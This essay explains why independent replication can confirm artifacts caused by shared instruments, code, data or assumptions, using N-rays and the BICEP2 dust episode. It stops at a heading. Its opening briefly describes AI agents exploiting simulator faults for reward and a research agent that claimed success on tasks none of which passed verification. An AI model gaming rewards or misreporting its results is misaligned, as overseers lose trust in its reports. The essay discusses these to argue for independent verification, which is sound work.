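# Why independent replication can confirm an artifact: shared systematic errors in science and among AI replicators

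## What a replication can and cannot rule out

Replication means repeating a study to see whether its result recurs. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines replicability as consistent results across studies of the same question, each with its own data. It counts replication among the main ways scientists build confidence in a result, but warns that a successful replication does not guarantee that the original result was correct. This warning matters most when the original study and the replication share a faulty part.

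Suppose operators reward an AI agent for each anomaly it finds. The agent is a language model that plans and runs experiments with software tools, and an anomaly is a result that accepted theory does not predict. To guard against flukes, the operators have a second instance (another running copy of the model, with its own prompt, tools and context) repeat the experiment before they give the reward. Both instances use the same simulator, which has a bug that adds a little energy at every collision. The first instance reports a system that gains energy without a source. The second gets the same result, so the operators reward a finding that the bug produced. A miscalibrated sensor used in both runs of a laboratory experiment would have the same effect.

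An artifact can pass a replication check because the check tests whether the result recurs, and a result caused by shared equipment recurs at least as reliably as one caused by nature. Neither AI instance has to cheat for this to happen. A search rewarded for finding anomalies is drawn to the faulty parts of a simulator, where anomalies are plentiful, and agents trained by reward have often exploited such faults.

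*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) already uses a reward of this kind to search a dataset for surprising hypotheses. A language model states its belief in a hypothesis before and after a test, and the search earns a reward when the average belief crosses 50%. Each test is a Python program run on the supplied dataset. Human annotators examined 175 of these tests on one dataset and judged about 98% of them valid and faithfully coded. That is a good record for the programs, but it doesn't show whether the dataset is correct. If someone had entered a column in the wrong units, the system could earn rewards for surprises caused by the error, and a second instance running a second program on the same table would confirm them.

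*Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (Kim, 2026) describes an experiment in which sixteen separate sessions of one model searched a database of 12,499 metal-organic frameworks, which are porous crystals of metal and organic parts, for the one that stores the most methane. Fifteen named the same copper framework. Their capacity figures ranged from 206.7 to 207.2 cubic centimetres of gas per cubic centimetre of crystal, a spread smaller than the uncertainty of the simulations. But the database entry was incomplete. The real crystal holds charged molecules between its layers. Curation of the database had removed them along with the solvent, so the simulator counted the empty space as room for methane. Kim had required eight of the sessions to reproduce their headline figure before reporting it. All eight did, including seven that had named the faulty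 entry and one that had never examined it.

### Random and systematic error

Any measurement can contain random and systematic error, and repeating the measurement can reduce only the random error. The JCGM, the international committee that sets the terminology of measurement science, defines random error as error that varies unpredictably across repeated measurements, and systematic error as error that stays constant or varies predictably. The cause of a systematic error may be unknown, and nobody can correct for the error until they know it exists.

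Suppose an object weighs exactly 100 grams, and ten laboratories weigh it in turn on one scale that reads 2 grams high. Each weighing also carries a random error of about 1 gram. The laboratories get 101.2, 103.1, 102.4, 100.9, 102.0, 101.7, 103.3, 102.6, 101.1 and 101.7 grams. The average is 102.0. In symbols, laboratory *i* reads

x<sub>i</sub> = T + b + e<sub>i</sub>

where T is the true weight, b the scale's 2 grams and e<sub>i</sub> the random error of that weighing. Averaging n readings shrinks the random part in proportion to 1/√n, so ten laboratories bring it down from 1 gram to about 0.3, and a thousand would bring it down to about 0.03. The 2 grams stay where they were. The average converges on T + b, which is 102, and it converges with growing precision: ten laboratories would publish something like 102.0 ± 0.6 grams, a range that leaves out the true weight altogether.

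Comparing the laboratories' readings with one another cannot reveal b either, because subtracting one reading from another cancels b and leaves e<sub>i</sub> − e<sub>j</sub>. The readings would differ by the same amounts whether the scale was perfect or off by 50 grams. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) proves the corresponding result for several AI systems that extract figures from company filings. It splits each system's error into a shared part and a part specific to that system, and shows that agreement is "blind to the common component".

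Detecting the 2-gram error requires something from outside the set, such as a standard weight or a scale of another make. The National Cancer Institute's *Types of Measurement Error* makes the same point about diet surveys, in which people who eat a lot tend to under-report what they eat. Surveying them on more days averages out the day-to-day variation but not the under-reporting. To detect that, researchers need a reference measure, such as a biological marker of intake, which they don't have for most components of diet.

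### Artifacts, and three ways to repeat a study

The extra 2 grams are an artifact, meaning a result produced by the way a study was done rather than by what it was meant to measure. A reproducible artifact appears again whenever someone repeats the study in the same way. WashU's *One researcher's artifact is another's result* describes the work of the philosopher Carl Craver and the anthropologist Talia Dan-Cohen, who found no standard definition of an artifact in the philosophy of science and set out to supply one. On their account, an artifact arises when a deviant causal process disturbs the normal path from the object of study to the data. Which processes count as deviant depends on what the researcher wants to learn. For example, kidney stones produce sparkles on an ultrasound image. An anatomist treats the sparkles as artifacts because kidneys contain no such thing, while a physician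 reads them as a sign of stones.

Researchers repeat studies in three main ways. In a computational reproduction they rerun the same code on the same data. In a direct replication they collect new data with methods as close as possible to the original. In a conceptual replication they test the same claim by a different method. Usage varies between fields, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reproducibility of Scientific Results* notes that direct and conceptual replication are really the two ends of a continuum. Five threats can make a result wrong, and the three procedures do not meet them equally well:

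| Threat | Computational reproduction | Direct replication | Conceptual replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance: a fluke in the sample | No; the same data contain the same fluke | Yes, given enough new data | Yes, if the results agree |
| Fraud | Only figures that the data do not yield; invented data pass | Exposes the false claim, though not the fraud behind it | As for direct replication, but a failure has more possible explanations |
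| Slip of execution: a misread dial, a miscopied number | Slips in reporting the analysis; a bug in the code recurs | Yes, unless the second team makes the same slip | Yes |
| Local fault: one laboratory's bad thermometer | No | Yes, if the second team uses its own equipment | Yes |
| Shared fault: a defect in something both studies use | No | No | Only if the new method leaves out the defective part |

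The last row follows from what direct replication is. In the psychologist Stefan Schmidt's scheme, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, a replicator should draw new participants and keep everything else the same to rule out chance. The replicator should keep the recruitment and instructions but change the setting and the way of measuring the outcome to rule out artifacts. A direct replication is therefore a strong test for flukes but a weak test for artifacts, and copying the original more closely makes it a weaker test for artifacts.

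Researchers should still do direct replications before moving on to new methods. The textbook chapter *Replication Studies* cites the psychologist Murray Sidman's warning that replicating with a changed method is a gamble. If the replication succeeds, it supports the claim more broadly than an exact copy could. If it fails, nobody can tell whether the original was wrong or the change of method made the difference, and someone has to do the direct replication anyway.

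### What replication achieves

Replication is worthwhile even if it only guards against chance. At the usual 5% threshold of statistical significance, a study of an effect that does not exist will still find one about once in twenty tries. A second study on fresh data has the same one-in-twenty chance of finding it by luck, so both will mislead about once in 400. Published findings need this check. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo, Daley and colleagues, 2026) reports replications of 274 claims from 164 papers, using samples large enough that a typical replication had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. About half of the papers (49.3%) held up, and the median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. Nobody could have told which papers would hold up just by reading them. A single failure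 does not refute a paper, however, since the second study can miss a real effect or differ from the first in some way that matters.

Replication can also win acceptance for a claim that contradicts prevailing opinion. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller reported a material that conducted electricity without resistance at 35 kelvin, which should have been impossible under accepted theory. Laboratories around the world got the same result, and the two won a Nobel Prize the next year, although no theory explained their finding. Failed replications can cast doubt on a claim. When one group reported in 1997 that carbon nanotubes stored remarkable amounts of hydrogen, others tried to repeat the measurement and could not. A failed replication may also reveal a condition that nobody had thought to write down. *Replication Studies* gives the example of an experimenter who was friendlier to the participants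 than the one in the other laboratory.

If anything, AI agents need the basic checks more than people do. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a research agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks, though none of the claims passed verification. The gap between claimed and verified success closed once the designers built compulsory verification into the system. Rerunning such an agent's work would by itself catch many errors.

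Tyner and colleagues nonetheless caution that a successful replication may share confounds, faulty measures or other design weaknesses with the original study, so that the result replicates but everyone misinterprets it. Their own replicators used the original materials wherever these were relevant and available. This is good practice for a direct replication, but it also means that a flawed questionnaire in the first study is used again in the second.

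### Different authors and independent errors

People often call a replication independent when different people carried it out. That kind of independence guards against fraud, one team's carelessness and an investigator's stake in the outcome. But the ten laboratories with the scale would all have been 2 grams out even if they had been in ten different countries, shared no staff and had no contact with each other.

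How much weight two studies' agreement deserves depends on error independence, which means that, given the truth, knowing one study's error does not help predict the other's. The condition "given the truth" is needed because two accurate studies will agree by both being right, which is no sign of a shared fault. If one in ten scales of a certain make reads 2 grams high, and the faults arise separately, two laboratories using different scales of this make will both read high in one case out of a hundred. If they share a scale, both will read high in one case out of ten, as often as a single laboratory would, so the second laboratory provides no check on the scale.

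A single researcher can come close to error independence by using different methods. Weighing an object on a spring scale and then on a beam balance with standard weights checks the instrument better than having ten teams use the same scale. Conversely, researchers who have never met can make the same error, and so can different AI models. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) put 198 science questions to four AI models from different families and found six on which all four agreed on an answer marked wrong. The paper counts four of the six as genuine shared errors. In one problem about a rotating body, every model set up the accelerating phase in the same way and got 2,500 revolutions, while the reference answer was 3,536. Arithmetic slips would have led to different answers. The same panel was never unanimously wrong on 530 mathematics problems, so shared errors seem to depend heavily on the subject.

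Studies commonly share five things, and each transmits an error in its own way:

- An instrument adds the same distortion to every reading anyone takes with it. A simulator counts as an instrument here, and so does the human eye, on which the many confirmations of N-rays depended in the early 1900s.
- Code with a bug turns sound data into the same wrong number for everyone who runs it, including teams who merely import the same software library.
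- A dataset passes a wrong or missing entry to every study that draws on it, however much their methods differ.
- An assumption leads investigators with separate equipment and separate data to misread both in the same way, as when cosmologists underrated the dust in our own galaxy in interpreting the signal from the BICEP2 telescope in 2014.
- An underlying AI model gives all its instances the same gaps in knowledge and the same habits of interpretation, so that what one overlooks the others tend to overlook. Separate models trained on similar data share some of these too: *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports a panel of nine model judges whose errors coincided so often that it was worth about two independent votes.

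The sixteen agents in Kim's experiment shared all five. The decisive error was in the dataset, and Kim concludes that neither the simulator nor the model miscalculated anything. It is harder to say whether the model helped the error persist. At least ten agents noted oddities in the copper framework, such as bare metal atoms and a very high proportion of empty space, but all of them took these oddities as an explanation for the crystal's excellent performance. One agent even calculated that the copper atoms carried a charge of +8, then balanced it with negative groups that the file did not contain. A different model might have rejected the entry because of the same signs, or it might have made the same mistake. Kim calls repeating the protocol with a second model the natural next test.

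## N-rays: many confirmations through the same human eye

In early 1903 René Blondlot, a physicist at the University of Nancy, wanted to know whether X-rays are polarized, meaning that they vibrate more in one direction than in others. He was a respected experimenter who had measured the speed of radio waves to within 1% of the modern figure. He used a tiny electric spark, placed in the beam from an X-ray tube, as a detector. If the rays were polarized, the spark should look brighter when it pointed one way than another, and to Blondlot it did. Then he found that a quartz prism seemed to bend the beam. Nobody had managed to bend X-rays with a prism, so in March he announced a new kind of radiation, which he soon named N-rays after Nancy.

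N-rays do not exist, but over the next year and a half many scientists reported seeing their effects, using their own equipment in their own laboratories. They all relied on the human eye at the limit of what it can see and knew what they were supposed to see.

### The observer as part of the instrument

To detect N-rays, an observer sat in a dark room and watched a faint glow, at first from the spark and later from a small gas flame, a platinum wire heated to a dull red, or a card painted with calcium sulphide, which glows weakly after exposure to light. Someone then blocked the supposed beam with a sheet of lead, wet paper or a hand. If the glow dimmed, and recovered when the obstacle was removed, this counted as detecting N-rays.

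Blondlot's collected papers, *"N" Rays* (1905), include instructions for observing the glow. The observer should look vaguely to one side of it, as an impressionist painter looks at a landscape, and make no effort to focus. Blondlot also said that the room should be quiet and free of tobacco smoke, and that some people never succeed.

The eye picks up faint light better away from the centre of vision, so looking to one side is sensible. But even a steady light then seems to change, because the eye grows more sensitive the longer it stays in the dark and because the gaze drifts. In *An Investigation of N-Rays*, Ramsey and Haseman describe months of attempts to repeat the experiments in the United States in 1904. The dim spot they watched seemed to brighten, move in a circle and shift about, and they decided that they could not rely on the eye at all.

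Observers who reported a change in the glow were therefore probably describing something they had experienced. They knew when the lead screen went in and what ought to follow, so expectation could lead them to connect the change with the screen. Blondlot's account also left plenty of room for error. He held that the effects took time to appear and disappear, so a change did not have to coincide with the movement of the screen. In February 1904 he added a second kind of ray, which dimmed the glow instead of brightening it, and reported that ordinary N-rays also dimmed a surface seen from the side. By then almost any change in brightness could fit the theory.

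Blondlot got similar results with different methods. He measured the refractive index of aluminium for the rays, which measures how strongly the metal bends them. For one component, a prism gave 1.68, while a lens at three different distances gave 1.67, 1.66 and 1.67. For the wavelength of another component, three diffraction gratings gave 0.00813, 0.00795 and 0.00839 micrometres, and a separate method using interference rings gave 0.0085. Blondlot put his errors at no more than about 4%. The agreement is less impressive than it would be if the methods had been fully separate, because each one ended with someone judging by eye where a faint glow was brightest. Whoever took the later readings could also know the earlier ones. Blondlot rejected the much longer wavelengths that another physicist, Georges Sagnac, had worked out.

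Blondlot made two tests that did not rely on the eye, and neither detected an effect. A thermopile, which turns heat into an electric current, responded to a candle 12 metres away but not to N-rays. He then measured the electrical resistance of the glowing platinum wire, which rises with temperature. The wire seemed to brighten and dim as usual, but the meter did not move, although it would have registered a warming of a sixtieth of a degree. The meter was also more sensitive than the eye, since it moved three divisions when an assistant changed the current by too little to alter the visible glow. Blondlot concluded that N-rays made the wire brighter without heating it, though he could equally have concluded that it had not become brighter.

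### Who confirmed the rays, and who could not

Popular accounts often say that about 120 scientists and 300 articles confirmed N-rays. The usual source for these figures is the physicist R. T. Lagemann's *New Light on Old Rays* (1977). However, MIT Libraries (2011) puts the number of articles published on the topic by 1906 at nearly 300, and critics wrote on the topic too. Hines's *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?* reports at least thirty published confirmations in the first year.

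The bibliography that Ramsey and Haseman compiled in late 1904 suggests that support for N-rays was concentrated. Roughly half of its ninety or so entries, which include sceptical ones, are by three men: Blondlot, his old collaborator Ernest Bichat, and Augustin Charpentier, who studied the rays in living bodies. More than three quarters of the entries appeared in the proceedings of the French Academy of Sciences. Each of the three men also had a good idea of what the others were seeing. Charpentier, for example, kept Blondlot informed of his unpublished work, which gave Blondlot the idea of looking for N-rays from compressed wood and glass, and he reported finding them.

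The claims multiplied quickly. Blondlot reported rays from hardened steel, including a knife from an ancient tomb. Charpentier reported them from nerves and from the brain, more strongly when the brain was active. Critics objected that body heat might be brightening his phosphorescent screen, so he cooled frogs on ice until they were colder than the screen, and the frogs still seemed to emit N-rays. This was a good control for heat, but Charpentier was still judging the screen by eye, which was the more serious source of error.

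The experiments mostly failed outside France, and the failures were public at the time. Lord Kelvin and William Crookes in Britain could not detect the rays, and neither could Otto Lummer and Heinrich Rubens in Germany. Ramsey and Haseman knew of only one English-speaking scientist who was sure he had seen the effect, F. E. Hackett in Dublin. The confirmations came largely from one scientific community, whose members used the same kind of detector and had the same expectation.

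Believers could explain why others failed to see N-rays. Blondlot wrote that some people see small changes in brightness at once, while others need practice. He also thought it pointless to show the experiments to an audience, because only a person directly in front of the screen would see the effect. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) notes that people could put conflicting results down to differences in eyesight. These explanations were plausible, since eyesight does vary, but they made seeing the rays the test of a competent observer. Anyone who did not see them could be discounted, so the observers who counted as competent would always agree that N-rays existed.

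### Wood's visit to Nancy

In September 1904 Robert W. Wood, an American optics expert who had failed to find the rays himself, went to Nancy to watch the experiments. According to The Skeptic's *The Blondlot Bombshell*, physicists who had failed to detect N-rays decided at that year's meeting of the British Association that one of them should go. Wood stayed for about three hours. He described the visit in a letter published in *Nature* on 29 September, in which he did not name the laboratory. Hines reprints the letter in full.

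His hosts first showed him the spark, which they said brightened when N-rays fell on it and dimmed when a hand blocked them. Wood saw no change, and they said his eyes were not sensitive enough. He suggested testing theirs by having them call out when he moved his hand in or out of the beam. They never got it right. When he held his hand still, they reported that the screen was alternating between bright and dark.

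Next they showed Wood a spectrum. An aluminium prism was meant to spread the rays out, and an observer moved a thin phosphorescent line through them, noting where it brightened. Wood was surprised that the observers claimed to find peaks less than a tenth of a millimetre apart in a beam 2 or 3 millimetres wide. In the dark, he removed the prism, leaving nothing to spread the rays, but the reported peaks stayed where they were. He also asked the experimenter and his assistant to judge from the glow whether he had placed the prism with its edge to the left or right. They were wrong in all three trials and blamed fatigue. Someone guessing would be wrong all three times in one case out of eight, so this result does not show much by itself, but people who could really see the spectrum should have been right.

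The last experiment used a large steel file. N-rays from the hardened steel were supposed to sharpen eyesight, and one of the Nancy observers said he could make out the hands of a dimly lit clock when the file was near his eyes, but not when it was moved away. Wood secretly replaced the file with a piece of wood the same size and shape, and the observer could still see the hands. When Wood left, he was almost certain that the changes in brightness were "purely imaginary".

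In every ordinary repetition of the experiment, the prism was in place and the observer believed it was, so either could account for the reported spectrum. More repetitions could not have shown Wood which one did. He removed the prism without the observer's knowledge, and the observer still reported the spectrum. Wood did not need a better detector for this test. He could use the same observers and apparatus, as long as the observers did not know what was in front of them.

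Blinding means keeping the observer from knowing which condition is in effect. It works even when every observer shares the same expectation, because nobody can match a report to a condition they don't know. The same principle applies to testing AI replicators.

### Why the photographs did not settle it

Blondlot's photographs looked like a strong reply to the charge that he was imagining the effect. N-rays left no mark on a photographic plate, so he photographed the spark. Half of the plate recorded the spark with N-rays falling on it, and the other half recorded it with the rays blocked by a lead screen wrapped in wet paper. He shifted the plate from one position to the other every five seconds, to the beat of a metronome, for a minute or two. Blondlot reported that in about forty such experiments, the half exposed with N-rays came out stronger every time but one.

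He admitted that the spark was unsteady but argued that its variations would even out over repeated exposures. But averaging could not remove effects that favoured the same half of the plate each time, and his procedure allowed several such effects.

Blondlot's photographs still depended on the human eye. Before taking one, he adjusted the spark by trial and error until it was very feeble and looked brighter to an observer under N-rays. He attributed his one failure to not having adjusted the spark well enough. The person moving the plate also knew which half was being exposed with N-rays. Wood estimated that the spark's brightness fluctuated by 25%, and he suspected that the operator might unconsciously hold one side in place for a fraction of a second longer. An extra half second on each five-second exposure would give that side 10% more light.

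Moving the screen could also change the spark itself. Ramsey and Haseman hung their screen on cords so that they could swing it silently in and out of the beam. After weeks of failure, they saw the spark dim as the screen went in and brighten as it came out, just as Blondlot had described. Then they adjusted the apparatus and the effect reversed. They noticed that the hum of the induction coil, which powered the spark, was changing along with the brightness, and found that slight pressure anywhere on the table had the same effect. The swinging screen had been tilting the table slightly and disturbing the coil. Because the spark really had changed, a camera would have recorded the change. Blondlot's screen moved back and forth with the photographic plate, so any disturbance it caused would have come at the same point in every cycle.

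In his letter Wood proposed an experiment to settle the matter. It used two screens, each made of thin aluminium sheets with paper sealed between them. The paper would be wet in one, which should stop N-rays, and dry in the other, which should let them through. One person would choose the screen and keep a record, sometimes using the same screen two or three times in a row. A second person would take a dozen or more photographs without knowing which screen was in place. This would have ruled out errors from unconscious timing, and largely those from disturbances like the tilting table, since the screens were otherwise identical. Wood thought the experiment would take a day.

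Blondlot instead improved his own method. Scientific American's *Photographic Records of the Action of N-Rays* (1905) describes 35 new trials, all positive and 23 strikingly so. The exposure without N-rays now lasted at least a second longer than the one with them, which was a fair answer to Wood's point about timing. An assistant listened to the spark through a telephone receiver, and the experimenters rejected any photograph taken while it sounded irregular. But nothing in the reported procedure kept the assistant from knowing when the rays were on. An assistant slightly more willing to overlook a surge in the spark at those moments would have biased the whole series in favour of N-rays.

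Scientific American nevertheless found the experiments free from any objection. It reported that photographs of other light sources showed no effect, and explained this by supposing that N-rays altered the spark itself. For two years, Blondlot and others had been watching N-rays brighten flames, wires and phosphorescent cards. According to the report, photographs could confirm the effect only with the spark, the hardest of these sources to keep steady.

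### Doubts about Wood's own account

The story of the missing prism rests on Wood's word alone, and he admitted that he arrived doubtful. In *The Theatre of the Blind* (1993), the sociologist Malcolm Ashmore treated Wood with the scepticism that most writers reserve for Blondlot. There are good reasons for this scepticism, since Wood does not say how many trials were run without the prism, names no witness to its removal, and writes only that its absence "did not seem to interfere" with the results.

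Later versions are more dramatic. In the American Physical Society's *September 1904*, Wood removes the prism and asks Blondlot to repeat the observation, and Blondlot insists that he sees the same pattern. Wood does not say in his letter who was reading the positions. The Skeptic's Dictionary repeats another version, also absent from the letter, in which the assistant saw no rays after Wood had put the prism back. If this happened, the assistant may have suspected Wood of tampering, and belief would again have shaped the report.

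The historian Spencer Weart argued in 1978 that Blondlot's assistant, who confirmed all his observations, had helped to mislead him. If Weart is right, the assistant mattered more than the famous account suggests, and his errors were not independent of Blondlot's.

Even without Wood's letter, there is enough evidence to reject N-rays. Researchers in Britain, Germany and the United States failed to replicate the effect, and Blondlot's own instruments registered nothing. H. Guilleminot also tried selenium, whose electrical resistance changes with light, and found that N-rays affected neither its resistance nor its response to light. The letter was persuasive because it explained how so many competent people could have seen something that was not there, which failed replications alone could not do.

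Support collapsed soon afterwards. Hines cites the historian Mary Jo Nye's finding that the French Academy received only one more confirming account in the following years. The Academy gave Blondlot its Leconte prize for 1904, but for his work as a whole. In 1907 a Frenchman named Piéron published a critical analysis of the affair, which The Spectator (1907) welcomed as a French admission that the British and German critics had been right.

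The chemist Irving Langmuir later used N-rays as an example of what he called pathological science, in which honest researchers fool themselves about effects at the edge of detection, claim great precision for them, and meet each criticism with a new excuse. The description fits the work at Nancy well, but it is easier to apply in hindsight, since real effects can also be faint when first noticed. Blondlot reportedly still believed in N-rays in 1926.

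## BICEP2: a signal that was replicated and was largely dust

Unlike N-rays, the BICEP2 signal was real. Sensitive electronic detectors recorded it, and a second set of receivers found it again. But the astronomers were wrong about its source, which was mostly dust.

BICEP2 was a small telescope at the South Pole. In March 2014 its team announced a faint pattern in the oldest light in the universe, apparently left by gravitational waves from the first instant of the Big Bang. *Detection of B-Mode Polarization at Degree Angular Scales by BICEP2* (Ade, Aikin and colleagues, 2014) gave the full account that June. By 2015 the team had combined its data with data from Planck, a European satellite, and found that much of the pattern came from dust in our own galaxy.

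### One pattern, two possible sources

The cosmic microwave background is light that the hot early universe released about 380,000 years after the Big Bang. It now reaches Earth from every direction as microwaves. According to the theory of inflation, the universe expanded almost exponentially for a tiny fraction of its first second. Inflation would explain why the universe looks so flat and uniform, but it extends physics far beyond tested conditions, so cosmologists sought more direct evidence by looking for traces of the gravitational waves that inflation should have produced.

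A gravitational wave stretches space in one direction and squeezes it in the perpendicular direction. This cools light travelling in the first direction and warms light travelling in the second. When an electron receives warmer light from two opposite sides than from the other two, the light it scatters is partly polarized. Gravitational waves in the early universe should therefore have left a pattern in the polarization of the background light when electrons scattered it for the last time.

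Astronomers draw the polarization at each point in the sky as a short line, and they separate the pattern into E-modes and B-modes. In an E-mode, the lines around a spot point towards it or form rings around it, and the pattern looks the same in a mirror. In a B-mode, the lines around a spot all slant the same way, like the blades of a pinwheel, and a mirror reverses the slant. Most of the polarization comes from density differences in the early universe, which have no handedness and so produce only E-modes. Gravitational waves produce both.

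B-modes can also arise later, when the gravity of matter in the light's path bends the light and converts a little of the E-mode pattern. This effect, called lensing, is strongest on small scales, while the waves from inflation should show up best in patches about two degrees across, four times the width of the full Moon.

Cosmologists describe the strength of the waves by the tensor-to-scalar ratio:

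r = P<sub>t</sub> / P<sub>s</sub>

Here P<sub>t</sub> is the power in gravitational waves and P<sub>s</sub> is the power in density variations at the same scale. Power means the square of the typical size of a ripple. If r is 0, there are no gravitational waves. A larger r means inflation took place at a higher energy. Theories of inflation predict very different values of r, so measuring it would rule out many of them.

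Dust in our galaxy can produce the same kind of pattern. The grains are about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre across and glow faintly with heat. They are not round, and the galaxy's magnetic field lines them up, which polarizes the glow. The field's twists are unrelated to the early universe and lack the mirror symmetry that would prevent B-modes. *Planck intermediate results. XXX. The angular power spectrum of polarized dust emission* (Adam, Ade and colleagues, 2014) found that dust puts about half as much power into B-modes as into E-modes. In a map at a single frequency, nobody can tell by looking whether a B-mode came from dust or from gravitational waves.

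### The 2014 claim

BICEP2 observed one patch of 380 square degrees, a little under 1% of the sky, from 2010 to 2012. All its detectors worked at one frequency, 150 gigahertz (GHz). At the scales where gravitational waves should appear, the team found more B-mode power than lensing could explain, an excess of 5.2 standard deviations (5.2σ). The best fit was r = 0.20, give or take about 0.06, and the data disfavoured r = 0 at 7.0σ. The probability of lensing and noise alone producing so strong a signal is about three in a trillion.

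The calculation allowed for noise, lensing and the chance that this patch of sky is atypical, but not for dust. It gave strong evidence that the sky contained a signal besides lensing, but none about the source of that signal.

The team ran 14 tests to check for faults in the telescope. In each test, they divided the data into two halves, made a map from each half and subtracted one map from the other. They compared scans to the left with scans to the right, early data with late data, inner detectors with outer ones, and data taken with the Moon above the horizon with data taken with it below. A fault that affected one half more than the other would leave a pattern in the difference, while anything in the sky would cancel out. The B-mode maps passed all 14 tests. The team also compared their map with one from BICEP1, an earlier telescope with a different kind of detector, and found the excess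 there at about 3σ.

These tests checked the instrument well, but they could not detect dust. Dust is in the sky, so it also cancels out, just as the 2-gram error of the shared scale does.

One existing result conflicted with the claim. The Planck team had already concluded that r was below 0.11 from temperature variations in the background light, which gravitational waves slightly increase. Ade and colleagues acknowledged the conflict in the BICEP2 paper and named unexpectedly bright dust as one possible cause. Their own data seemed to disfavour dust, so they also showed that a change to the standard model of cosmology could remove the conflict, though they did not endorse that change. In hindsight, the temperature limit was the more useful warning because it came from a different kind of measurement.

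### Several dust models with one assumption in common

The team had chosen their patch of sky because it looked unusually free of dust. In maps of the dust's total brightness, it was at least ten times cleaner than the average for sky far from the plane of the Milky Way. Earlier studies had predicted, with considerable uncertainty, that dust and other foregrounds (anything between us and the early light) would add the equivalent of r = 0.01 or less in such regions.

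The team had no public map of polarized dust to check this against, so it used models. At their usual settings, the models predicted dust power 5 to 10 times lower than the excess.

The published paper used five models, which may sound like five separate checks. But each needed a value for the polarization fraction, the share of the dust's light that is polarized, and in this patch all five put it between 5% and 6%. The fraction matters a great deal because power depends on its square. For one model, the team gave the approximate relation

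r ≈ 0.20 − 13p²

where p is the polarization fraction. At 5%, dust lowers r only to about 0.17. At 12 or 13%, it accounts for the whole signal and r falls to zero.

*Toward an Understanding of Foreground Emission in the BICEP2 Region* (Flauger, Hill and Spergel, 2014) examined where this number came from. The first version of the BICEP2 team's paper, in March, had used six dust models. Two openly relied on a preliminary Planck map shown at a conference in April 2013, and the other four used polarization fractions close to those in the map. If the true fraction was higher, all six models underestimated the dust signal, so their agreement was weak evidence that the signal was faint.

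The polarization fraction was probably higher. The conference map wasn't meant for quantitative work, and it seems to have included the cosmic infrared background, an unpolarized glow from distant galaxies. Because the fraction is polarized light divided by total light, including this glow would make it look too small. Mortonson and Seljak (2014) noted in *A joint analysis of Planck and BICEP2 B modes* that newer Planck maps, which corrected for the glow, showed average fractions of about 8 to 10% in faint regions. Raising the fraction from 5% to 8.5% would roughly triple the power from dust.

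The choice of patch may have made the problem worse. The newer maps showed that the polarization fraction tends to be higher where there is less dust, so by choosing a patch where the dust was faint, the team had probably picked dust that was more strongly polarized than usual. *An Introduction to the Planck Mission* (2017) notes more generally that polarized emission is not necessarily weakest where total emission is weakest.

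Both groups of critics then tested whether dust alone could fit the BICEP2 data. Flauger and colleagues measured the misfit with chi-squared, a statistic that is lower when the fit is better. Across all the scales measured at 150 GHz, gravitational waves without dust scored 8.5 and dust without gravitational waves scored 7.2. When they limited the fit to the larger scales and added the BICEP1 data at 100 GHz, the scores were 8.2 for gravitational waves and 9.9 for dust. Neither difference was large enough to decide between the two explanations. Their estimates of the dust were uncertain by a factor of three, so dust and lensing could explain the whole signal at the high end but left room for gravitational waves at the low end.

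Mortonson and Seljak let the strength of the dust vary freely and combined the BICEP2 data with Planck's temperature data. They got an upper limit on r of 0.11, compared with 0.13 from the Planck data alone. Without the assumption that the dust was faint, the data behind the claimed detection were slight evidence against strong gravitational waves.

Both analyses appeared in May 2014, within weeks of the announcement. In the BICEP2 paper, published in June, the team warned clearly that the dust models were too poorly constrained to rule out dust "bright enough to explain the entire excess signal". They had also dropped the model that relied most on the conference map. Flauger and colleagues had argued that noise in the models could hide a match between the predicted dust pattern and the observed one. The team replied that noise did not bias their comparison, but granted that the lack of a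 match might only mean that the models were poor.

Only one piece of the team's evidence against dust came from the signal itself rather than from a dust model. Dust is much fainter at 100 GHz than at 150 GHz, so a signal made of dust should hardly have appeared in BICEP1's 100 GHz map. The signal did appear there, which disfavoured dust, but only at 1.7σ. When the team simulated 500 skies in which dust caused the whole excess, 45 (9%) looked at least as unlike dust as the real data did. Comparing frequencies was the right kind of test, but BICEP1 was not sensitive enough, and the result was far too weak to support a claim of this importance.

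### The Keck Array finds the signal again

The Keck Array is a set of receivers at the South Pole, built to follow up BICEP2. *BICEP2 / Keck Array V* (Ade, Ahmed et al., 2015) reported its results from 2012 and 2013, when five receivers observed the same patch of sky as BICEP2 at the same frequency. The Keck data again showed an excess above 5σ, and the two experiments agreed within their uncertainties. Combining their maps raised the excess above 6σ.

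This was close to an ideal direct replication. The new receivers were similar to the old one, but several parts that might have caused a false signal were different:

| Part of the study | BICEP2 | Keck Array | Could the repeat expose an error here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telescope mount | The mount BICEP1 had used | A different mount, from two older experiments | Yes |
| Cooling | A bath of liquid helium | Mechanical refrigerators | Yes |
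| Readout chips | Older design | About 1,000 times less sensitive to uniform magnetic fields | Yes |
| Detectors | One set | Five new sets of the same type, with a redesigned antenna feed | Defects in one set, and some design faults |
| Lenses and filters | Two-lens design | Essentially the same design | Defects in one set, but not design faults |
| Site | South Pole | South Pole | No |
| Frequency | 150 GHz | 150 GHz | No |
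| Patch of sky, with the dust in front of it | Same patch | Same patch | No |

The replication was good evidence against an instrument fault. A stray magnetic field, for instance, would have affected the two experiments very differently. Some faults in the shared optical design could have affected both in the same way, but the BICEP2 team had measured how each detector responded to a source at different angles and calculated that the false B-modes from such faults would be far weaker than the signal.

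The replication could not distinguish dust from gravitational waves, because either would produce the same excess for anyone observing the same patch at 150 GHz. The extra data reduced the noise and raised the significance from 5.2σ to more than 6σ, but this was only stronger evidence that the excess was not a chance fluctuation.

The Keck team wrote that the contribution of foregrounds was uncertain and that the signal needed confirming "whether cosmological or galactic in origin". But a reader who saw only that a second experiment had confirmed BICEP2 at more than 5σ could easily have taken the result as support for gravitational waves.

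### Comparing two frequencies

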